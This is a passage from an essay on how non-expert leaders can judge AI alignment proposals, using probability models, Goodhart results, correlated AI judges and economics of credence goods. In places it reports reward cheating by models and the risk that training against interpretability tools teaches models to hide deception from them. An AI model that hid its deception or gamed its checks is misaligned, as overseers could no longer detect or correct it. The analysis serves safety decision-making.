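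Dai also suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't decide based only on visible problems. A leader could act on this advice without understanding any particular hidden problem, for example by insisting on a larger margin of safety. But anyone can oppose any system forever by saying that it may have problems nobody can see. Another participant suggested recording how long people have tried and failed to describe how each proposed problem would lead to catastrophe, and taking the problem less seriously the longer they fail. This would be a useful habit, though it would also lead people to discount problems that are merely hard to explain.

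### How a cheap wrong proposal gains from pressure

A discussion with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced a simple model of when companies adopt safety measures. In this model, a company builds aligned systems if the pressure to use sufficiently reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. The pressure comes from its own leaders and employees, among others. Similar pressure already gets companies to spend money on animal welfare and reducing environmental damage.

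The inconvenience can be mundane. One deliberately silly example was a technique that requires engineers to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than the usual Python. Haskell isn't fundamentally worse for the purpose, but switching would be a lot of annoying work because all the machine-learning tools are in Python. Other techniques might need many human raters, whom machine-learning researchers tend to dislike dealing with, or independent critics whose concerns the company has to take seriously.

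In the model, a company might ignore a good technique because it is indifferent, because it is unwilling to take the trouble, or because the technique would make it uncompetitive. According to the Redwood answer, people worried about AI risk could probably persuade basically all existing companies to do fairly easy things, which is encouraging if those things work.

The model concerns techniques that people already know to be good. It is easy to extend it to leaders who cannot judge. Let P be the pressure that a company would relieve by adopting the correct proposal, and let C be the inconvenience of doing so. A wrong proposal has a smaller inconvenience, c. It relieves only a fraction f of the pressure, because it does not convince everybody. If the company chooses whichever proposal relieves more pressure for the trouble it causes, it will choose the correct one only if P − C is greater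 than fP − c, which means that

P(1 − f) > C − c.

Suppose the pressure is 10, the correct proposal has an inconvenience of 8 and the wrong one has an inconvenience of 2. If the correct proposal is the only one available, the company adopts it, since 10 is more than 8. If both are available, the company chooses the wrong one if it relieves more than 40% of the pressure. The company can therefore choose the wrong proposal even if it doesn't satisfy most of the people pressing the company.

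More pressure helps only if some people can tell the proposals apart. If the pressure doubles to 20, the wrong proposal has to relieve more than 70% of it to win. But if the wrong proposal convinces everyone, f is 1, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no amount of pressure will make the company choose the correct proposal. A campaign that only demands more alignment could then get a company to adopt the cheap wrong proposal sooner. The campaigners would also be satisfied, so there would be less pressure to replace it.

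The numbers are invented, and real companies can adopt several techniques at once. But if the wrong proposal in the example relieved half the pressure, the remaining 5 would not be enough to get the company to add the correct one. One forum commenter was more hopeful, guessing that company leaders have enough private doubts to adopt an effective alignment method if they had one. On this view, almost all the difficulty is in finding the method. That seems plausible if the method is obviously effective or has no convincing rivals.

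Yudkowsky and Soares use bank passwords as an example of leaders sticking with bad technical advice. Banks have long made customers choose passwords full of digits and symbols. According to a well-known 2011 cartoon, a computer making 1,000 guesses a second would need three days to find such a password, but 550 years to find four common words in a row. In 2017 the person who wrote the official American guidelines behind these rules apologised for them, but many banks still enforced such rules in 2025 despite the calculation and the apology. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the chief executives may not know whether to believe a critic or their own expensive consultants, or that good passwords may not matter much to profits. If the second explanation is right, the banks lack pressure to change rather than knowledge, but it is hard to tell from the outside which explanation applies.

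### Elon Musk's truth-seeking AI

Some leaders have their own alignment proposals. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he thought a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI would be safest because he expected a superintelligence to find humanity much more interesting than its absence.

He set out the argument at greater length on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in February 2026. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with that mission would have to seek the truth, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands. It would also have to exist, and it would want more intelligence in the universe. It would be curious about where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to continue. Musk did not expect people to stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than they are, so his plan depends entirely on the AI's values. He presented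 the argument as a matter of probabilities and the mission as the best goal he could think of.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that humans are more interesting than rocks, and that eliminating them would only slightly increase the number of identical robots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that an AI looking for interesting things would compare humans with everything else it could make, including robots that differ from one another. An AI that wanted to know humanity's future would also find it easiest to predict if humans were extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

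This objection seems decisive against the claim that truth-seeking alone would make an AI safe, and understanding it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Musk heard a version of it from Patel and kept his view, so a lack of technical training doesn't fully explain why he holds it. Mowshowitz suggests that Musk is used to treating goals as rough guides, which gives him bad intuitions about a system that pursues a goal as far as it can. Mowshowitz also thinks Musk is surrounded by sycophants, so good objections may seldom reach him in a form he takes seriously.

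Yudkowsky and Soares raise the separate objection that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk himself complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". The incident shows that in 2025 xAI lacked the kind of control that Musk's plan requires, though one badly chosen instruction is poor evidence of what better training could do.

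Musk also argued that developers should never make an AI lie, and he blamed forced lying for the murders committed by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This part of the plan has merit, because an AI that never deceived anyone would be much easier to supervise. People could ask about its intentions and believe the answer. But an AI that seeks the truth may not tell it, and Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about the laws of physics and still lie to people. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Although a successful launch is good evidence that the AI understands rockets, it is little evidence of the AI's goals.

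When Patel asked how xAI would stop models from cheating to earn rewards, Musk gave a better answer. He wanted tools for looking inside a model and tracing a mistake or deception to its origin, which is a mainstream research aim, and he praised Anthropic's work on them. Mowshowitz suspected that Musk meant to train models against whatever the tools found, which could teach the models to hide their deceptions from the tools. A leader could easily approve the tools and miss the danger of using them that way.

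Truth-seeking is also a very convenient safety plan for an AI company, because customers will pay for accurate answers anyway. It would do well in the pressure model even if it convinced only some people who worry about safety.

A listener who cannot follow the technical arguments might judge a leader by how they talk. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that promises to make AI care about truth "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem". Judging this way may help a listener reject plans as vague as Musk's, but it would be less useful for spotting a wrong proposal from people who sound like careful engineers.

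By September 2026 Musk was relying on other people's judgement, at least about the danger. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes him saying that we should believe the many people at Anthropic and OpenAI who call their own models very dangerous. Trusting them is a sensible way for an outsider to learn that there is a problem, but it is less helpful for choosing a solution, because they disagree about what would work.

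### How far technical training helps

Musk knows a great deal about rockets but is not an AI researcher. Yann LeCun is one of the most distinguished AI researchers and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he proposed making AI submissive to people. Yudkowsky and Soares find LeCun's plan too vague to criticise in detail. They argue that training an AI to respect guardrails while it is weak has little bearing on what it will pursue when it is much more capable.

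LeCun agreed that existing systems were very difficult to control, and said in 2023 that people would therefore not give agency to systems of that type. By 2025 many companies were building agents from them. LeCun was right that the systems were hard to control but wrong about what companies would do with them, and a decision-maker has to judge both.

Ilya Sutskever is a better example of what expertise can add. In 2012 he helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously, and he later became OpenAI's chief scientist. In July 2023, the month Musk launched xAI, Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that nobody had a solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. They could tell that the available proposals were inadequate, and that ability alone would keep a leader from accepting many proposals that don't work.

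Sutskever might still have been unable to recognise a correct proposal. His plan with Leike left much of the research to AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares, like the earlier critics, doubt that people could judge the results. Researchers with similar training also disagree about how serious the danger is. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on AlexNet with Sutskever, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk of AI taking over. LeCun, who shared the field's highest award with Hinton, has dismissed that risk.

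Expertise also helps little when the expert lacks the authority to act on it. According to Fortune (2025), the launch of ChatGPT set off a rush for funding that the safety-minded Sutskever could no longer control and that strengthened Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2023, Sutskever and other board members fired Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the company the following year.

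## The probability of picking the correct proposal from many

Even a well-trained leader judges alignment proposals imperfectly. How often he adopts a wrong one depends on how well he judges, how many proposals compete, and whether he can reject them all. Simple probability models show how much each factor matters, but they can't give the real odds because nobody has measured the inputs for alignment.

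### Taking the highest score

Suppose a leader has N proposals to choose from, and exactly one is correct. He forms an impression of each, which we represent as a score, and adopts the proposal with the highest score. Luck affects the scores, since he may read one proposal when he is tired and hear about another from a friend. Assume the wrong proposals' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The correct proposal's score has the same spread around an average of d. If d is 0, the leader cannot tell the correct proposal from the wrong ones, and a larger d means better judgement.

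To find the chance that the correct proposal wins, start with one possible score for it, x. The relative likelihood of that score is φ(x − d), where φ is the height of the bell curve. A wrong proposal scores below x with probability Φ(x), which is the area under the curve to the left of x. If the scores are independent, all N − 1 wrong proposals score below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹. Multiplying these together and adding up the results for every possible x, from minus infinity to infinity, gives

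P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx.

Psychologists use the same formula to study how well people pick out a faint signal from several alternatives. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists its values for up to 1,000 alternatives, and *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives a simple approximation that is almost as accurate. The formula gives the following chances of picking the correct proposal.

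| Leader's judgement (d) | 2 proposals | 10 proposals | 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 0 (drawing lots) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

A leader with d = 1 chooses correctly between two proposals about three times in four, so people would probably think he has good judgement. With ten proposals he is right about a third of the time, and with a hundred only 8% of the time. His accuracy falls even though he judges each proposal as well as before, because the highest score among 99 wrong proposals is typically about 2.5, which the correct proposal rarely beats. To be right nine times in ten, he would need a d of about 1.8 with two proposals, 3.0 with ten and 3.9 with a hundred.

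If wrong proposals tend to be cheaper, simpler or more flattering to the company, d can be negative. With d = −0.5 and ten proposals, the leader picks the correct one about 4% of the time, compared with 10% by picking at random. Reading the proposals more carefully by the same standards would make this worse, because it would reduce the role of luck in the scores and the wrong proposals would win more often.

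*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with AI-written answers to school mathematics problems. A checker chose one of 32 answers to each problem. An answer picked at random was right 21% of the time. A perfect checker raised this to 77%, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 32. Reversing 10% of the perfect checker's verdicts lowered its success rate to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. A checker that judged answers only by whether they had the proper format did no better than chance. A leader who judges proposals by how professional they look may do equally badly.

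### Being allowed to choose none

A leader who always adopts the highest-scoring proposal will adopt a wrong one if they are all wrong. The leader could instead accept only proposals that pass review. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is correct, and a reviewer passes 90% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, on average 0.9 correct ones and 9.9 wrong ones pass, so a proposal that passes is correct only about 8% of the time. This figure is low even though the reviewer is fairly good, because wrong proposals greatly outnumber correct ones.

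Further reviews help a great deal if they are independent. A correct proposal is nine times as likely to pass each review as a wrong one, so each pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99. A proposal that passes two reviews is correct 45% of the time, and one that passes three is correct 88% of the time.

Producing more proposals does not have this effect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied AI systems that generate N candidate answers and submit a random one of those that a checker accepts. Let a be the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The system then submits a correct answer with probability

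(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second part approaches 1, and the probability of success levels off at a/s. In the example with one review, a is 0.009 and s is 0.108, so the limit is again 8%. Even if an AI system wrote a million alignment proposals at the same base rate, the probability would not exceed this limit. This is a precise version of Leike's point that computing can make up for wrongly rejecting proposals but not for wrongly accepting them.

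A leader who works with scores can get some of the benefit of screening by adopting the highest-scoring proposal only if it clears a bar. But as proposals are added, it becomes more likely that a wrong one will clear a fixed bar. If the bar is 2 and no proposal is correct, at least one clears it 21% of the time with ten proposals and 90% of the time with a hundred. Raising the bar to about 2.8 brings the figure for a hundred proposals down to 21%, but a correct proposal with d = 1 would then clear the bar only 3% of the time, rather than 16%. If the leader's judgement is weak, a bar high enough to keep out the wrong proposals will also keep out nearly every correct one.

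Three independent reviews reject a correct proposal 27% of the time, which causes delay because somebody then has to revise it or find another. Iyengar describes an AI agent that tried to fix real software problems and succeeded 32.5% of the time on its first attempt. When a second AI screened the fixes and the agent could not try again, success fell to 25.1% because the second AI rejected some good fixes. Stricter screening became worthwhile once the agent had several attempts. However, this scoring treats a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, and a wrong alignment proposal could be far worse than none.

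Whether to wait depends on what waiting costs. Let q be the probability that a proposal is correct. Suppose that adopting a correct proposal is worth 1, adopting a wrong one costs 9, and waiting costs w. The leader should then adopt the proposal if q − 9(1 − q) is greater than −w, which means that

q > (9 − w)/10.

If waiting does no harm (w = 0), q has to exceed 90%, and even a proposal that has passed three reviews falls just short. If w is 6, q only has to exceed 30%, so the leader should adopt a proposal that has passed two reviews, even though it is more likely to be wrong than correct. A company that expects a reckless competitor to overtake it may think w is this high. If competitors agreed to wait too, w would be lower, and it would be reasonable to demand better evidence.

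### Reviewers who share a blind spot

The improvement from 8% to 88% depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three miss the same flaws and so pass the same proposals, the later reviews rule out no more proposals and the probability stays at 8%.

A small blind spot shared by all the reviewers also makes their combined approval much less reliable. Suppose that 1 in 100 wrong proposals has a flaw that no reviewer can see, and that the reviewers are otherwise independent. Each reviewer still passes 10% of wrong proposals overall, so checking reviewers one at a time would not reveal the blind spot. But a proposal that passes all three reviews has only a 41% chance of being correct. Almost all the wrong proposals that pass have the invisible flaw, and a fourth or fifth reviewer from the same group would not catch it.

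Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of AI judges falls short of independence. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

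independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, adding any number of similar judges would never bring the total above about 2.6.

When the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and in each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

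Panels of people did better. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people had about four to six effective votes. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave. The task was also much easier than judging an alignment proposal. Specialists who learned the subject from the same few papers may be less independent than ordinary people reading short sentences, and Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases as one reason a safety assessment could be overconfident.

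In the screening example, one reviewer's objection stops a proposal. If a majority decides instead, a larger panel is more likely to reach the verdict most experts favor. Suppose 60% of experts would approve a wrong proposal. A majority of nine experts chosen at random would approve it 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single expert, and a very large panel would almost always approve it. If only 40% of experts would approve it, the majority of nine would make that mistake 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single expert.

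Both effects appear in Iyengar's data. A third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of correct ones from 93% to 96%, but barely changed the final success rate. On difficult science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, the same change raised the success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points. Adding reviewers is therefore worthwhile only if most of them can see the flaw. Otherwise, a leader needs a different kind of reviewer and a rule that lets a minority stop a proposal.

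### Why the winner is worse than it looks

Choosing the best-looking option also leads to overestimating it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the evaluators are honest and each estimate is right on average. The option with the highest estimate probably had good luck in the evaluation, and that luck doesn't carry over into use.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. With ten such options, the highest estimate averages about 1.5, and with a hundred, about 2.5.

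The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the winner's score then depends more on merit. The expected disappointment is 0.54 if the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first reported.

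Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before the evaluation. Suppose that the true values of proposals vary around an average of m with variance v (the square of the standard deviation), and that the errors have variance e. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a proposal's value is

m + (score − m) × v/(v + e).

If v and e are equal and m is 0, a winner that scored 2.5 is worth about 1.25. When all the scores are equally uncertain, this adjustment doesn't change their order, so the leader would still pick the same proposal. But the adjustment helps him decide whether that proposal is good enough, and how many other precautions to keep after adopting it.

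Adjusting the scores for error can change the ranking when the leader knows some proposals better than others. The blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you* that a poorly understood option can rank above a better one because its estimate is noisier. Suppose the true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Critics have examined proposal A for years, and it scores 1.5 with an error of 0.5. Proposal B is new and exciting, and scores 2 with an error of 2. After the adjustment, A is worth 1.2 and B only 0.4. A leader who goes by the raw scores will choose B, largely because nobody has had time to find its flaws.

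To make the adjustment, the leader has to know roughly how large the errors are. A company can learn this for ordinary problems by recording how much each safety method was expected to help and how much it actually helped. The company will have no such record for systems much more capable than any that exist.

### When one great error beats everything

If the errors are normally distributed, being more selective still helps. The winner is overrated, but it is usually better than an average proposal. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, being more selective can fail to help at all.

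Two strangers with an extremely large combined height are probably both tall, but if they have an extremely large combined fortune, one of them probably has nearly all of it. This is because wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not. A proposal's score is the sum of its true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error.

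Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assumed that value and error are independent, and looked at options whose total score (value plus error) exceeds a bar. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of these options falls back to the average for all options as the bar rises, so extreme selection gains nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of these options rises without limit.

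One proposal with an extreme error can remove the benefit of choosing from many. Suppose a leader picks the highest-scoring of 999 proposals, where each score is the proposal's value plus an error, and values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's value is on average about 2.3 above the mean. Now add one proposal of average value whose brilliant presentation adds 10 to its score. It wins nearly every time, so the winner's average value falls to about the mean.

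The result can be worse than average if value and error are connected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that under some heavy-tailed errors, a higher score can go with a lower value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors, so selecting more strongly for high scores drives the value down to its minimum. Something like this could happen with alignment proposals if leaving out the expensive part of a method makes it both less safe and much more attractive.

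No one knows whether people's errors about alignment proposals are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two AI models gave to text looked light-tailed, but this is weak evidence about executives' errors. Endorsements may create heavy tails, since praise from one famous person draws attention to a proposal, which leads to more praise.

One precaution is to limit how much an outstanding impression can count, for example by having reviewers only pass or fail each proposal. But when scores are informative, this can lower the chance of choosing correctly. On the mathematics problems, Iyengar found that submitting the answer with the highest combined score succeeded 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for choosing among answers that AI judges had accepted. On the science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single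 judge's verdict. A leader would need some test cases with known answers to find out which method works better with his reviewers.

### Several correct proposals, and authors who respond

The models so far assume that exactly one proposal is correct. If 10 in 100 are correct, a leader with d = 1 picks a correct one about 53% of the time, compared with 8% when only one is correct. After a single review, 50% of the accepted proposals are correct, and after two independent reviews, 90% are. Raising the share of correct proposals can therefore help as much as adding a reviewer. An open call for proposals helps if the new proposals are correct as often as the old ones, but does harm if it mostly attracts wrong ones.

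A leader may also be able to combine proposals. If one of 100 proposals is correct and d = 1, adopting the five highest-scoring ones includes the correct one about 25% of the time. This is a big improvement if the five are compatible and the company will pay for all of them. But one method can undermine another. For example, training a model against the tools that inspect it can teach it to evade them.

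Proposals also change in response to criticism. If whoever wrote the correct proposal can answer every objection and the other authors cannot, a few rounds of criticism might raise d from 1 to 2. With ten proposals, this would raise the leader's chance of choosing correctly from 34% to 67%. Criticism lowers d if it mainly teaches the other authors what reviewers want to hear. An adviser with a stake in the outcome may also slant his answers, which none of these models accounts for.

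More capable authors can fool the same reviewers more often, even without trying to. Iyengar compared 17 AI models whose programs had to pass a fixed set of tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from one of the weaker models and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. If the reviewers in the screening example passed 31% of wrong proposals instead of 10%, a proposal accepted by three independent reviews would have a 20% chance of being correct, down from 88%. A company that has measured its reviewers' accuracy on human proposals would have to measure it again before relying on them to judge proposals written by AI.

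Finally, the screening model assumes that each proposal gets one attempt at each review. In practice, a rejected author might keep trying new reviewers until one approves. If each independent reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a wrong proposal, the proposal has a more than 50% chance of being approved within seven attempts. If every author makes up to seven attempts and the leader hears only about the approvals, an approved proposal is correct only about 2% of the time, compared with the 1% base rate. The leader can prevent this by choosing the reviewers himself and asking to see every rejection.

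## Theories of how to rely on experts one cannot check

A leader who chooses his own reviewers still has to work out whom to choose. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem in other settings, from juries to car repairs. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert himself. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

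### What a novice can use

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot judge its truth from what he knows, and exoteric if he can. The important steps in an argument for an alignment proposal are mostly esoteric, so the leader usually cannot follow the argument to its conclusion. But he may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has more expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give those too.

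This is enough to mark down an author who ignores obvious questions. It is less useful against an author who has prepared a fluent reply to every objection, which is easy to do with a capable AI model. It can also count against an honest author who admits that nobody knows the answer to a hard question.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if some of them are copying others. Suppose expert X has endorsed a proposal, and then expert Y does too. According to Goldman's analysis, Y's endorsement should multiply the odds that the proposal is correct by

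P(Y endorses, given that X does and the proposal is correct) / P(Y endorses, given that X does and the proposal is wrong).

Suppose expert X has endorsed a proposal and expert Y then endorses it too. If Y would endorse 80% of the proposals X endorses, whether they are correct or wrong, Y's endorsement adds no evidence. If Y would endorse 80% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones, Y's endorsement raises the odds that the proposal is correct fourfold. So the leader should ask how Y could have caught a mistake that X missed. Y might have run a separate experiment, or gone through X's reasons looking for objections that X had not considered. A leader can ask this without understanding the research, although two experts who worked separately may still share an assumption.

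Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them pass trainees who share their methods and basic beliefs. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can train and study models, but nobody has earned a credential by aligning a system more capable than people, so no certifier can test for that skill. Even an established profession can have impressive credentials and doubtful expertise. Goldman's example is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health professionals.

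An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A leader can easily ask who pays the author of a proposal and who gains if the company adopts it, though an author with no conflict of interest can still be wrong. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders can hardly detect.

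Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. A novice can therefore check an astronomer's past predictions without learning astronomy. Once he has identified a few real experts, he can also place some trust in the people they trained or recommend.

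An alignment researcher can build a track record on questions that experiments soon answer, such as whether a training method will reduce cheating on coding tasks. But the leader still cannot check whether the method would work on a system able to do serious damage when the decision has to be made. A good record on the smaller questions is some evidence of good judgement on the larger one, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

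### Buying repairs, treatments and alignment methods

A leader who cannot identify the best expert might instead try to give all the experts a reason to serve him well. Economists have studied this for credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after buying them. After a repair, a driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed a new part. The mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he did not do. Someone selling an alignment method could likewise supply a cheap method that isn't enough, an expensive one that isn't needed, or one that leaves out a part the company paid for.

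In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested possible remedies on 936 students. The students traded for sixteen rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round, a customer was equally likely to need a major or a minor treatment, but did not know which. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points and the minor one 2. Sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the customer, and insufficient treatment was worth nothing. Sellers posted their prices first and learned what a customer needed only after he had agreed to trade. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

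The experiment had sixteen versions, covering every combination of four conditions. Under liability, a seller could not give insufficient treatment. Under verifiability, a seller could charge only for the treatment he actually gave. Under reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had met before, and under competition they could choose among the four sellers. These are the results for seven of the versions:

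| Conditions | Customers who traded | Insufficient treatment among those needing the major one | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% |

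Economic theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market fully efficient. Liability came close, but verifiability on its own made almost no difference. In theory, a seller who can charge only for what he provides will set prices that earn him the same profit on both treatments, because customers will then trust him to choose the right one. In practice, only about 4% of price offers made the two treatments equally profitable, and about 95% made the minor treatment more profitable. Competition lowered prices by about two points and attracted more customers, but did not reliably improve their treatment. Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers were honest and gave the right treatment every time.

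An auditor who confirms that a company used the method it named provides something like verifiability. That prevents one kind of fraud but does not show that the method was sufficient. The experiment suggests that the company should also remove any reward for recommending the weaker method, for example by paying its safety team the same whatever the team advises. Making several teams compete for the contract would not be enough.

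The experiment was also easier than alignment in two ways. First, customers learned after each round whether their treatment had worked. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, 57% traded again in the next round after sufficient treatment, but only 32% after insufficient treatment. Second, sellers always knew which treatment was right. Liability gives a seller a reason not to supply something he knows to be inadequate, but if he sincerely believes in a wrong proposal, liability can at most make him check more carefully.

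It is also unclear what liability would mean for an irreversible failure. In the experiment, the rules made insufficient treatment impossible, whereas real liability usually means paying damages afterwards. If the failure kills everyone, nobody can sue. Even if people survive and the courts work perfectly, a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $100 trillion of damage stands to lose only 1% of that amount, so it has far too little financial reason to prevent the damage.

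Liability would therefore have to apply before the disaster. A regulator could fine companies for smaller, visible failures, such as hiding a bad test result or leaving out a promised safeguard, or make them buy insurance against such failures. This would discourage dishonesty and carelessness. A regulator could come closer to the rule in the experiment by forbidding deployment until the company had shown that its method was sufficient, but the regulator would then have to judge whether it was.

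### Why one forecaster can fool a test

Track records may not get around this difficulty. To check one, a leader only has to compare an expert's forecasts with what happened, but an expert who knows he is being tested may forecast strategically. Economists have proved that under certain conditions, someone who knows nothing can pass any test that a true expert would pass.

Suppose a tester who knows nothing about the weather asks for one forecast of the chance of rain tomorrow. He wants to pass at least 95% of truthful experts, whatever the real chance is. If the real chance is 50%, a truthful expert will say so. The tester therefore has to pass a forecast of 50% whether or not it rains, since otherwise he would fail this expert at least half the time. This means that somebody who knows nothing can be sure of passing by saying 50%.

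Over many days no single forecast is this safe, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass by choosing his forecasts at random in the right way. The reason can be shown with a game in which he picks a theory of the weather, an opponent picks the actual weather for the whole period, and the forecaster wins if his theory passes the test. If he knew the probabilities with which the opponent chose each sequence of wet and dry days, he could announce them as his theory, which would be true and so would pass at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that he can do just as well without knowing those probabilities. Some way of picking theories at random passes at least 95% of the time against every possible sequence of weather.

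Sandroni and Olszewski proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that if experts may propose any theory, no test that reliably passes true theories is guaranteed to expose an ignorant expert who is trying to pass within a fixed number of periods. Eran Shmaya proved a similar result for a very broad class of tests that compare an expert's predictions with outcomes. One such test is calibration, which checks, for example, whether it rained on about 30% of the days when the expert gave a 30% chance of rain.

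These theorems weaken the case for relying on track records less than they seem to. They show that a winning strategy exists, but it may be very hard to find. They also assume that the tester accepts any theory and has no views of his own. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, showed that a tester who starts with suitable beliefs about what is likely can usually tell informed experts from uninformed ones. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), restricted experts to theories that someone could learn from data. Each expert had to name a date by which he would know enough to make a sharp prediction. An informed expert passed this test, and an uninformed one could not manipulate it.

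Even with unrestricted theories, some tests work. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed that such a test has to use the expert's predictions about what would follow from data nobody has yet. The expert would have to state in advance what he would expect after each possible result, instead of giving one forecast at a time.

A leader could apply this by asking a method's author, before an experiment, to predict a number and to say what they would conclude if the result were very different. Someone who says only that the method will "probably generalise" can explain almost any result afterwards. This test might fail some honest experts who have good reason to be vague, but if a test never fails a true expert, an ignorant one can pass it too.

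### Why comparing two forecasters works better

It is easier to find out which of two experts is informed. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proved that a simple test can do this to any desired precision in a fixed time, even if the tester knows nothing about the true probabilities. The test compares how much probability each expert assigned to the events that occurred.

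For example, suppose one forecaster correctly gives an 80% chance to the likelier weather each day, while an ignorant one always says 50%. The evidence favouring the informed forecaster is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each day the likelier weather occurs, and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 each day it does not. If the likelier weather occurs on eight of the first ten days, the evidence favours him by about 7 to 1. If it occurs on forty of the first fifty, the evidence favours him by about 15,000 to 1.

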